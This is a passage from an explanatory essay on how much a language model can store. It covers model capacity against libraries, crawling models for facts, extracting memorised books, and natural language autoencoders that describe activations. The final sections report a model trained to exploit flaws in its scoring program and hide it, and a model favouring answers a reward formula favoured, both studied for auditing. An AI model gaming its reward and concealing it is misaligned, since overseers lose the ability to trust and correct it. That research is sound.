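The Library of Congress is the hardest to measure. People have long used it as a unit of data, usually equal to 10 terabytes. *Transferring Libraries of Congress of Data* (2011) traces that number to a 2000 study by Peter Lyman and Hal Varian of the University of California, Berkeley. Their stated assumptions were 26 million books at 8 megabytes each, for compressed page scans, but these multiply to about 200 terabytes. The library's own *How many Libraries of Congress does it take?* (2012) collects later press examples that imply other sizes. One article described 32 terabytes as five times the library's size, which implies about 6 terabytes, and another described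 500 terabytes as twice its size, which implies 250.

The number of books in the Library of Congress gives a rough estimate of how much text they contain. The library's *General Information* page lists 25.77 million cataloged books among 178.2 million items in fiscal year 2023. *How Much Information Is There In the World?* (Michael Lesk, 1997) gives the usual allowance as 1 megabyte of plain text per book, or about 167,000 words. At that rate, the cataloged books contain about 26 terabytes of text, or 4.3 trillion words. The true total could easily be half as large, since a 300-page book with 300 words on each page has only 90,000 words. The estimate also treats all the books as English, although Scientific American reports that about half of the collection is in other languages.

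FineWeb, one example of a training corpus, is an English dataset that Hugging Face filtered from 96 snapshots of the web taken between 2013 and 2024. A summary of *FineWeb* gives its size as 15 trillion tokens and about 50 terabytes on disk, or 3.3 bytes per token. English tokens average closer to four characters, which would make the plain text about 60 terabytes. Compression of the stored files may explain the difference.

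| Collection | Words | Plain text | At one bit per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia Britannica (2010) | 44 million | 264 MB | 33 MB |
| English Wikipedia (March 2026) | 5.1 billion | 31 GB | 3.8 GB |
| Library of Congress, cataloged books | 4.3 trillion | 26 TB | 3.2 TB |
| FineWeb | 10 trillion | 60 TB | 7.5 TB |

The last column uses Shannon's rough figure for the entropy of English.

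### How much English a model amounts to

The same rate converts a model's bits into a length of English text. The lossless row below assumes 11 bits per parameter, about what existing compressors achieve. The last two rows use the capacities measured with random sequences and with invented biographies.

| | 8 billion parameters: bytes | Characters | Words | 1 trillion parameters: bytes | Characters | Words |
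|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw file, 16 bits | 16 GB | 128 billion | 21 billion | 2 TB | 16 trillion | 2.7 trillion |
| Lossless compression, 11 bits | 11 GB | 88 billion | 15 billion | 1.4 TB | 11 trillion | 1.8 trillion |
| All memorised data, 3.6 bits | 3.6 GB | 28.8 billion | 4.8 billion | 450 GB | 3.6 trillion | 600 billion |
| Facts only, 2 bits | 2 GB | 16 billion | 2.7 billion | 250 GB | 2 trillion | 333 billion |

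At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model has room for about 94 percent of English Wikipedia. A trillion-parameter model has room for 117 Wikipedias, or roughly a seventh of the Library of Congress's cataloged books. At 2 bits per parameter, the smaller model has room for about half of Wikipedia and the larger one for 65 Wikipedias.

The largest models with published weights now have more than a trillion parameters. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. The company released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the largest open model in the world. If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter holds at Kimi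 K3's size, which nobody has tested, the model could store about 10 trillion bits. That is equivalent to 1.7 trillion words, or almost 40 percent of the Library of Congress estimate.

A better code for English would change these numbers. Tan, Li and Shen's best model needed 0.56 bits per byte for encyclopedia articles. At that rate, all of English Wikipedia would take about 17 billion bits, and the smaller model's 28.8 billion bits could hold it 1.7 times. But decoding the text would require the 31-billion-parameter model that supplied the probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter model that stored Wikipedia in its own weights would have to use some of that space to model English.

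A model trains on far more text than it can store and retains material from all over that text, so a model with room for Wikipedia does not contain Wikipedia.

### Comparing files byte for byte

Qwen3-8B takes up 16 gigabytes, about half the 31 gigabytes of English Wikipedia's plain text, but comparing a model with a text collection by file size can be misleading.

Plain text uses eight bits to store each character, but each character of English carries only about one bit of information. The byte-for-byte comparison therefore underestimates the amount of text needed to write down the weights by a factor of eight. Written out as ordinary English, the 16-gigabyte file would be at least four times as long as Wikipedia.

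As an estimate of how much training text the model can hold, the comparison has another error in the opposite direction, because most of the 16 bits in each parameter don't hold training data. Using 3.6 bits instead of 16 divides the estimate by 4.4, while correcting the text figure multiplies it by 8. The two errors partly cancel, so the naive estimate of half of Wikipedia is within a factor of two of the better estimate, 94 percent of Wikipedia.

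That is a coincidence, because a model's file size depends on how many bits store each parameter. *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* describes another trillion-parameter model, which its developer designed to run with 4-bit weights. If all its parameters used 4 bits, its file would be 500 gigabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for a 16-bit model with as many parameters. The files would be about the size of 16 and 65 Wikipedias, even if both models had learned the same things.

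### A model and its own training data

Morris and colleagues open their paper on memorisation by comparing the size of a recent model with that of its training data. The model has 8 billion parameters ("around 32GB on disk") and was trained on 15 trillion tokens ("around 7TB on disk"). By those figures, the training data are about 220 times larger than the model.

Seven terabytes must be too small for 15 trillion tokens, because it allows less than half a byte per token, which isn't enough to store even one letter in an ordinary text file. At four bytes per token, the text takes up 60 terabytes, and FineWeb, which has the same number of tokens, takes up 50 terabytes. The text would need 7.5 terabytes at one bit per character, but files on disk are normally much larger than that. The 32 gigabytes for the model correspond to 32 bits per parameter, but most developers publish their weights at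 16 bits, which would make the model 16 gigabytes. With 60 terabytes of text and a 16-gigabyte model, the text is 3,750 times the size of the model, rather than 220 times.

This doesn't affect the paper's measurements of capacity, which come from random sequences of known length, but it does strengthen the comparison's point that the model can't be storing most of its training text. The text contains about 60 trillion bits, and the model can hold 28.8 billion, or 0.05 percent of them. Spread evenly, that would be one bit for every 520 tokens, which is roughly a page of print. A trillion-parameter model trained on the same text could hold 6 percent of it, or about one bit for every four tokens.

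### How long it would take to read

A common estimate is that adults silently read English nonfiction at an average of 238 words per minute. Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026) estimate in *Wikipedia at 25* that one person would need about 38 years to read every English Wikipedia article. That implies reading 250 words per minute, 24 hours a day.

A person who reads 238 words per minute for eight hours every day reads about 42 million words a year. At that rate, the Britannica would take a little over a year and English Wikipedia 123 years. English text containing as much information as an 8-billion-parameter model can store, at 3.6 bits per parameter, would take 115 years, and the model's raw 16-bit file, written out as English, would take about 510. For a trillion parameters at 3.6 bits each, the text would take 14,400 years. A team of 14,400 people could finish it in one year if each read a different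 1/14,400 of it.

Someone reading Wikipedia would never finish, because it grew by about 800,000 words a day in 2025, more than twice what a person can read in 24 hours without stopping. A model's weights stay fixed once its developer publishes them, but the developer would have replaced even a small model many times before anyone finished reading it.

### How much a reader would remember

A person who read every word would still have to remember it. According to Lesk's summary, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated the capacity of human long-term memory in 1986 from how fast people take in words and pictures, how fast they forget, and how much adults need to know for their normal activities. His five estimates ranged from 0.5 to 3.4 billion bits and averaged 1.8 billion, or about 227 megabytes.

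An 8-billion-parameter model at 3.6 bits per parameter can hold 16 times that average, and a trillion-parameter model about 2,000 times. The comparison is very loose, because Landauer used people's behaviour to infer what they retain, whereas Morris and colleagues measured how well models could reproduce random tokens, which people are bad at remembering. Landauer's own estimates also differ widely. Lesk cites another of them, that people take in and remember about a byte per second. Over a lifetime of 2 billion seconds, including sleep, that gives 2 gigabytes, which is nine times the average and equals the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model at 2 bits per parameter.

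Lesk also estimated how much language a person encounters. In the 1990s the average American spent about 1,590 hours a year on television and films, with perhaps 120 spoken words per minute, and 354 hours reading, which Lesk put at 300 words per minute. That is nearly 18 million words a year, or 1.2 billion over 70 years. The estimate leaves out conversation, and habits have changed since. The lifetime total is a quarter of the length of today's English Wikipedia, and people forget most of what they hear and read.

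### Why a library is readable anyway

One person reading eight hours a day would need about 100,000 years to read the Library of Congress's cataloged books, and would remember almost none of them. People still consider the library readable because they can look up a subject, find a few books, and read a chapter.

Finding one item in a very large collection takes little information. Twenty-five yes-or-no answers are enough to single out any of 25.77 million books, since 2²⁵ is about 33.6 million. Twenty-three are enough for any of Wikipedia's 7.15 million articles, and an article of average length then takes three minutes to read. The work is in arranging the collection so that the answers lead readers to what they need. The Library of Congress employs people to arrange its collection and keep revising the arrangement. Its law librarians, for example, moved 3,984 titles from an obsolete shelving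 system into the main classification (Library of Congress, 2025). Readers can also ask the staff for help, and the staff answered more than 681,000 reference requests in fiscal year 2023.

Lesk argued that once disks could hold everything people wrote, no person would ever read the average piece of information, and librarians would have to concentrate on selection, searching and judging quality.

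A text of 4.8 billion words, or even 600 billion, could be usable if readers could look things up in it. A catalogue makes this possible for a library because each book keeps its words together and has a subject. Cataloguing the sentences that arithmetic coding produces from weights would be useless, because their apparent subject, such as gardening, would be unrelated to what the weights encode. The weight file has a header, but it lists the location and size of each block of weights without describing what the block does.

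## Writing out the facts and passages a model has stored

A program can catalogue a language model's knowledge by subject by asking it questions and recording the answers, even though individual blocks of weights don't correspond to subjects. This doesn't require access to the weights, so it works even on models whose developers keep them secret. The catalogue is readable from the start, but it is hard to tell how much of the model's knowledge it captures.

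### Crawling a model for facts

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, built a very large catalogue of this kind, called GPTKB, from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It stores each fact as a *triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT). The procedure is a crawl, much like the way a search engine follows links between web pages:

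1. Start with one name, called the seed. Hu and colleagues chose Vannevar Bush, an engineer who described a system of linked documents in 1945.
2. Prompt the model for all the facts it can give about that name, as triples.
3. Have the model separate the objects that name particular things, such as MIT, from dates, numbers and ordinary phrases.
4. Add the new names to a queue, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of them.
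5. Merge duplicates, such as the relations "isA" and "instanceOf".

Step 3 keeps the crawl on topic. Early versions also collected translations and other facts about words. The prompt had to be reworded too, because at first the model returned about as many triples for obscure people as for Einstein. The final prompt suggests 50 to 100 or more triples for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for others.

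The crawl reached Alan Turing in two steps from the seed and Kyoto in three. Hu and colleagues stopped it after ten steps. By then they had prompted the model with 5.8 million names and received a non-empty answer for half of them. GPTKB contains 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities (named things). The crawl took 27 hours and cost $3,500, including trial runs.

Anyone can search the result like an ordinary database and so study the model's knowledge as a whole. For example, GPTKB has 318,000 triples that name someone's spouse, but only 8,000 of them have a matching triple in the other direction. The model often names B as A's spouse when prompted about A, but does not name A when prompted about B.

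The same team repeated the crawl on stronger models, using GPT-4.1 for *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) and GPT-5.1 for version 2.0, described in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026). The last column gives the share of about 1,000 sampled triples that an automatic check confirmed from web pages.

| Version | Model | Triples | Entities | Cost | Time | Confirmed |
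|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 | 27 hours | 31% |
| 1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | $14,136 | 18 days | 75.5% |
| 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $6,992 | 70 days | 92.8% |

Most of the unconfirmed triples in the first version were plausible, and the check marked only 7 percent as false. But the model also produced entities that don't exist, such as an "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" followed by an "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI". *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025), an analysis of version 1.5, still lists hallucination, inconsistency and ambiguity as major issues.

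Version 2.0 mainly addresses ambiguity. Earlier versions identified entities mostly by name, so the city of Munich and the film *Munich* became one entry, while "New York City" and "The Big Apple" became two. In version 2.0, every entity has an identifier and a short description. When a new triple mentions Munich, the program retrieves the five existing entries with the most similar names, and a model uses the triple as context to choose one of them or start a new entry. The triple (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich) refers to the film, because Amalric is an actor. The database keeps 309 entities called "Faculty of Law" apart. When Hu and colleagues identified entities by name alone, they got 365 eurozone members. Version 2.0 has 30, and the true number is 21.

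The descriptions also account for part of the apparent gain in accuracy, because a fact about "Munich" is hard to confirm without knowing which Munich it concerns. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB 2.0*, report that the share of confirmed triples fell from 92.8 to 80 percent when the checker couldn't see the subject's description, which is much closer to the 75.5 percent for version 1.5.

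### Whether a crawl ends and repeats

If a model held a fixed list of facts, a crawl would eventually run out of new names, and a second crawl would find the same facts. Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested both predictions in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, using crawls restricted to a single topic: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, or the companies in Germany's DAX 40 stock index.

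The researchers ran ten crawls per topic with GPT-4.1-mini, and all 30 finished. A Babylon crawl took about three hours and found around 1,670 entities and 11,700 triples. When they translated the prompt into Italian, German or French, the Babylon crawl was still running after 96 hours. It kept producing longer variants of names it already had, such as "government of Elam" followed by "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Some other models didn't finish in English either. Llama 4 Scout produced 2.5 million triples, most of them hallucinated, and a smaller model called Teuken got stuck repeating a Babylonian name with one more syllable each time, as in "Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu".

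Whether a crawl ends also depends on its settings. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a tool for running such crawls on any model. In the 2025 study, the model gpt-oss-120b finished the Babylon topic in about an hour, but in tests of the new tool it was still running when a six-hour limit stopped it. A much larger crawl about Germany, with the model Gemma 4, ended after 6.3 days with 223,237 triples. Of crawls with no topic restriction, Giordano and Razniewski could report none that had ended, and a single topic that sets off endless hallucination would be enough to keep one going forever.

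Repeated crawls found similar amounts but not the same items. Two Babylon crawls with identical settings shared only about a third of their combined entity names. When names with nearly identical meanings were counted as matches, about 58 percent of the names in one crawl had a match in another. For King Hammurabi, one crawl returned 14 triples and another returned 40, including all 14. Missing a single name can also remove many others, because the crawl then misses every entity it could reach only through that name. Well-known entities recurred more reliably than obscure ones, and keeping only the entities that appeared in several crawls gave a more stable list.

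### A million encyclopedia articles

Triples are awkward to read, so for *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles instead. The crawl works the same way, except that the program adds the subjects linked in each article to the queue. The models wrote about 1.3 million articles without looking anything up. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million, and Llama-3.3-70B and a DeepSeek model wrote roughly 120,000 each. At around 885 words per article, GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia is about a sixth as long as English Wikipedia.

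To check the articles, the program splits each one into up to ten claims and retrieves the Wikipedia page on the same subject. Another model judges whether the page supports each claim, contradicts it or does neither. In a random sample of 1,000 GPT-5-mini articles, 567 had a corresponding Wikipedia page. Those pages supported 68.4 percent of the claims and contradicted 1.2 percent. The remaining 30.5 percent were neither supported nor contradicted.

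The unverifiable share grew with distance from the seed. One link away, Wikipedia supported 94 percent of claims, but six links away it supported only 56 percent. The share it contradicted never rose above 2 percent. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model's knowledge extends beyond the available evidence. But the numbers would be the same if the model filled articles on obscure subjects with plausible inventions that no source contradicts. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge in their companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), that the evidence can't distinguish between these explanations.

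Other sources can sometimes support claims that Wikipedia doesn't. For an article about the annual meeting of a linguistics association, Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims, and a search of selected reliable websites supported five of the other six. Results were worse for subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover. The websites had usable evidence on 311 of the 433 sampled subjects of this kind, and supported 57.6 percent of the claims about them.

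The three models also wrote about different subjects. Only 20,417 subjects appeared in the first 120,000 articles of all three encyclopedias, which is 7.3 percent of the subjects that any of them covered and about 17 percent of each model's own list. Saeed and Razniewski take this as evidence that the models know different things. But a crawl that stops at 120,000 articles shows which subjects came up early, and a model could probably write about many of the subjects missing from its list. Prompting each model for the others' subjects would test this more directly.

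### How much information 100 million triples hold

The first GPTKB is convenient for comparing extracted facts with a model's capacity because Hu and colleagues published the necessary counts. If the triples are grouped by subject, naming the subject adds almost no bits per triple. If all 567,000 relations are equally likely, specifying one takes log₂ 567,000 ≈ 19.1 bits. Choosing an object from the 2.9 million entities takes log₂ 2,900,000 ≈ 21.5 bits. The remaining objects are dates, numbers and phrases. If they are about as long as the average entity name, 22 characters, they take 22 bits each at one bit per character.

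| Part | Number | Bits each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 101 million | 19.1 | 1.93 billion |
| Objects that are entities | 37 million | 21.5 | 0.80 billion |
| Other objects | 64 million | 22 | 1.41 billion |
| Entity names, listed once | 2.9 million | 22 | 0.06 billion |
| All | | | 4.2 billion |

This comes to about 42 bits per triple. The relations should take fewer bits than estimated, because a few are very common ("instance of" alone appears 3.1 million times). Many objects are also easy to guess from other triples, since someone born in Lyon, for example, is probably French. But one bit per character is a low estimate for short phrases with little context. Counting only the 31 percent of triples that the web check confirmed would reduce the total to about 1.3 billion bits.

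OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4o-mini, but Hu and colleagues cite press estimates of about 8 billion parameters. At 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, a model of that size could hold 16 billion bits, and the triples would take up between 8 and 26 percent of that capacity. If similar facts filled the rest, the full list would have about 385 million triples, or about 48 billion for a trillion-parameter model.

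Hu and colleagues express the same comparison as 79 parameters per triple. At 2 bits per parameter, 21 parameters could hold 42 bits. The other 58 may hold facts the crawl missed, other kinds of knowledge, or nothing useful.

The published file takes up far more space, 3.8 gigabytes or about 30 billion bits, because it stores the names as plain text.

### Passages stored word for word

Triples discard the wording of the training text, but models also store some passages word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured this for 200 books and 14 models with published weights.

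Cooper and colleagues take 100 consecutive tokens from a book, give the model the first 50, and calculate the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the 50 individual token probabilities, so it is normally tiny. Even if every token had a probability of 90 percent, the product would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. They count a passage as extractable if this probability is at least 0.1 percent. A code based on the model's probabilities needs at most 10 bits for the last 50 tokens of such a passage. Fifty tokens would take 185 bits at 3.7 bits per token, the rate Zhong and colleagues reported for Reddit stories.

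They repeated the test every ten characters and recorded how much of the book fell within an extractable passage. To check for false positives, they ran the test on four books published in 2025, after the Llama 3.1 models had finished training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

The results vary greatly between books and between models. The table shows how much of two novels falls in passages that each model has at least a 1 percent chance of reproducing. All three models were trained on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that includes both novels.

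| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

The models memorised little of most of the 200 books, as with *Sandman Slim*. Less than 2 percent of a typical book was extractable even from Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised more than any other model tested. The same model had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and about half of *The Alchemist*. Two models of similar size from other developers, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had memorised only 4 and 6 percent of *The Alchemist*.

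Limited capacity explains part of this. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model can store about 252 billion bits. If the books in Books3 average a million characters each, the collection contains about 200 billion bits and would fit. But such a model also trains on other text, and a 15-trillion-token corpus contains 60 trillion bits, more than 200 times what the model can store.

Repetition seems to strongly influence which passages a model memorises. The seven largest models all memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain famous lines that appear widely on the web. Popular books are also more likely to have been copied and quoted elsewhere. Training choices matter too, since newer Llama models generally memorised more than older ones of similar size. Cooper and colleagues caution that nobody fully understands why models memorise some texts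 and not others.

A passage with a low score may still be in the weights. About 12.5 percent of *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. Requiring an exact match also misses passages that the model reproduces with a changed word or comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to include them, which follows about 20 of the most probable continuations at once and adds up the probabilities of those that differ from the original by only a few tokens. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the probability rose from 14 percent for the exact text to at least 36 percent with two close variants included. On Wikipedia text, the share of passages extractable from OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42 to 2.57 percent.

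Both methods require the tester to have the book, so they can confirm that a model has stored a text but can't reveal an unknown one. If the model produces a passage with a probability of 0.1 percent, someone without the book would need about a thousand attempts to get it and couldn't tell which attempt was right.

*Harry Potter* was an exception. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it generate the book 50 tokens at a time, using its own output as the next prompt. Their program had to insert a new chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

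### Why extraction gives a lower bound

Extraction gives only a lower bound on what a model has stored, because every extraction uses a limited set of prompts. If the model outputs a passage that wasn't in the prompt and is too long and specific to be a coincidence, the passage must have come from the weights. A passage that no prompt has brought out may still be stored, since a different prompt might produce it.

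Hu and colleagues ran the same prompt about Vannevar Bush 100 times. In 52 runs the model returned about 21 triples, and in another 32 it returned about 38. Together, the 52 shorter answers contained 79 different triples, although some were paraphrases, so a single answer of that length would have missed most of them.

Changing the prompt can have a larger effect. In the GPTKB Studio tests, Gemma 4 gave 63,900 facts about San Francisco in Spanish and 51,200 in English. In Saeed and Razniewski's test on 500 articles, having GPT-5-mini write a fact sheet before each article raised the share of supported claims from 89.5 to 93 percent. They also gave models political personas. In articles about Dutch colonisation, models with a left-leaning persona used more words such as "plunder", while those with a conservative persona wrote more about development, with little change in accuracy.

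The bound applies only to confirmed output, so Llama 4 Scout's 2.5 million triples about Babylon are not evidence that it has stored 2.5 million facts. Even a correct triple may be a guess, such as French nationality for someone with a French name, and the model need not store a fact it can guess. The bound is much more reliable for long passages, because the chance of guessing 50 tokens of an unfamiliar book is negligible.

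### Skills that a list of facts leaves out

The triple (firm, overtime rate, 30 dollars per hour) records what the overtime network learned about the firm, but not how to subtract contract hours from hours worked, or that the payment is zero when the result is negative. A list of outputs, such as 150 dollars for 45 hours on a 40-hour contract, would need a separate entry for every combination of contract hours and hours worked.

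Language models have far more of this kind of knowledge. Hu and colleagues note that their count covers only encyclopedic facts and leaves out knowledge of language and procedures. Their crawl follows only named things, so it never visits subjects such as verb endings or long division. Even some ordinary facts fit poorly into triples, which have room for only one subject and one object. A distance involves two places and a number, so GPTKB 2.0 contains a relation called "distanceToDresden".

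A person can also prompt a model to explain a skill, such as long division. The model may give the textbook rules, but these don't necessarily match the calculation it performs when it divides two numbers. Checking whether they match requires examining the model's activations and weights.

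## Translating internal states and weight changes into plain language

Researchers have trained language models to describe the activations and weights of other models, usually near-copies of themselves. The best-known method for activations is the *natural language autoencoder*, which Anthropic published in May 2026. It pairs a model that turns an activation into text with one that rebuilds the activation from the text.

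An activation is temporary. When the overtime network computes h = 10 for someone who worked 45 hours on a 40-hour contract, a good description of that value would be "five hours beyond the contract". It wouldn't mention the firm's rate of 30 dollars, because the network multiplies h by its last weight only afterwards. A description of an activation can therefore reveal what a model is working with at one moment, but it leaves out most of what the weights store, because the model uses little of that at any given moment.

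### From an activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses three copies of one language model. The *target* is the model under study, and its weights stay fixed. The *verbaliser* receives an activation from the target, inserted in its prompt in place of the numbers for a word, and writes a short text. The *reconstructor* receives only that text. It is a copy of the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation, plus a final step that converts its last activation into a guess at the original.

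Training tries to make the guess ĥ close to the original h, which is first scaled to length 1:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

To make this number easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the error from always guessing the mean activation h̄. The result is the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

Always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.8 and the reconstructor's average error is 0.2, the FVE is 0.75.

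When the verbaliser started as a plain copy of the target, it wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore gave the verbaliser and the reconstructor a *warm start*. They cut off texts at random points, took the target's activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would need to notice to predict the next words. For a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty that broke off in the middle of the word "Joseon", the summary covered the unfinished word, the formal style of the chronicle and the court meeting that had to come next. The verbaliser learned to produce such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This training gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

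The rest of the training needs no summaries. The reconstructor can learn from its errors in the ordinary way. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, because its output is a series of words, which can't change by small amounts as numbers can. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one, and the training algorithm makes the descriptions with the smallest errors more likely. The finished pairs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

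The loss doesn't require the text to be English, so the two models could develop a private code, like the sentences about an aunt's garden that encoded the overtime weights. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising. A KL divergence penalty discourages this by penalising the verbaliser when its next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the verbaliser has to balance better reconstruction against staying close to its initial writing style.

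Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions for a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information the reconstructor used was in the text's ordinary meaning.

### How 150 tokens can stand in for 65,536 bits

Each activation of Qwen3-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. The verbalisers that Anthropic released for four open models write 130 tokens on average and 150 at most, according to Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. With Qwen3-8B's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 152,000 ≈ 17.2 bits, so a description of that length carries at most

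150 × 17.2 ≈ 2,600 bits.

That is 4 percent of the activation's raw size, and only random strings of tokens would reach it. At 3.7 bits per token, the rate measured earlier for ordinary stories, 150 tokens carry about 555 bits, or less than 1 percent of the raw size. Yet the released pairs have an FVE of about 0.75 to 0.80.

These figures are compatible because the FVE doesn't measure the share of bits recovered. Most of the 65,536 bits record each number far more precisely than the score requires. For values on a bell curve, rate-distortion theory gives the minimum number of bits for each independent direction in which activations vary:

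½ × log₂(1/(1 − FVE)).

An FVE of 0.75 takes exactly 1 bit per direction. If activations varied equally and independently in all 4,096 directions, reaching that FVE would take 4,096 bits, which is too many for the text, and 555 bits would give an FVE of only 0.17. So the variation must be much more structured. If nearly all of it lay in about 500 directions, 555 bits would be enough.

Activations have structure partly because the target computes each one from the text before it. Without added randomness, an activation can't contain more information than that text. A 150-token story has only about 555 bits, and if a verbaliser copied it in full, a copy of the target could recompute the activation exactly. Claude's verbalisers quote some of the text but can't copy all of it, because their descriptions are limited to fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer.

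The reconstructor also starts with a lot of knowledge. Given the description "formal Korean history, unfinished word", its layers can compute the kind of activation such text usually produces. Those layers contain billions of bits that don't count towards the length of the description, just as the receiver's language model didn't count in arithmetic coding.

The descriptions are short compared with activations but long compared with the text the target is processing. Describing one layer's activations for every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 1.3 million tokens. Doing the same for a 15-trillion-token training corpus would take about 2 quadrillion. On three of four datasets, Torrielli and colleagues found that an auditor could describe only 5 percent of the positions, chosen by their place in the conversation, and keep 95.8 percent of the success rate in finding a description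 of a threat.

### Edits, training errors and hidden motives

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions to test whether they were related to the target's behaviour. They gave the target, Claude Opus 4.6, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model then used "rabbit" as its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two resulting activations, and added a multiple of it to the target's activation at the end of the first line.

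When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" at a different layer in the older Claude Haiku 3.5.

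In the couplet, the added activation might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem by changing a word that doesn't name a number. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adding the resulting difference to the model's activations made odd answers much more common. The model's original tendency to give even numbers was fragile, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

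An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. Well before the model switched languages, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language it would use, in one case before the user had mentioned vodka or given any other plausible clue. This suggested that the model had learned from examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

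In a more demanding test, an AI agent had to find the common motive behind the odd habits of a version of Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained this model to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents with the descriptions succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to the training data. Agents with other tools succeeded less than 3 percent of the time.

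Here the descriptions did reveal stored knowledge, because the prompts caused the model to use it. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights also held that knowledge. The choice of layer also mattered, as descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them.

### Useful descriptions with false details

The descriptions often contain invented details, or *confabulations*. For the carrot couplet, one description included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were correct more often than names or quotations, and that statements recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking any conclusion by another method.

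Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured usefulness and accuracy separately. One AI judge received only the description and answered questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense. It also picked the true continuation from ten candidates. A second judge received the text as well and checked each claim against it. The results for the four released verbalisers were:

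| Target model | Questions answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A false detail can still be informative. If a passage is about a singer's real name and the description gives a false name, the reader still learns that the passage is about someone's name. The last column may also be somewhat harsh, because a correct statement about the model's plans would count as unsupported if the text didn't imply it.

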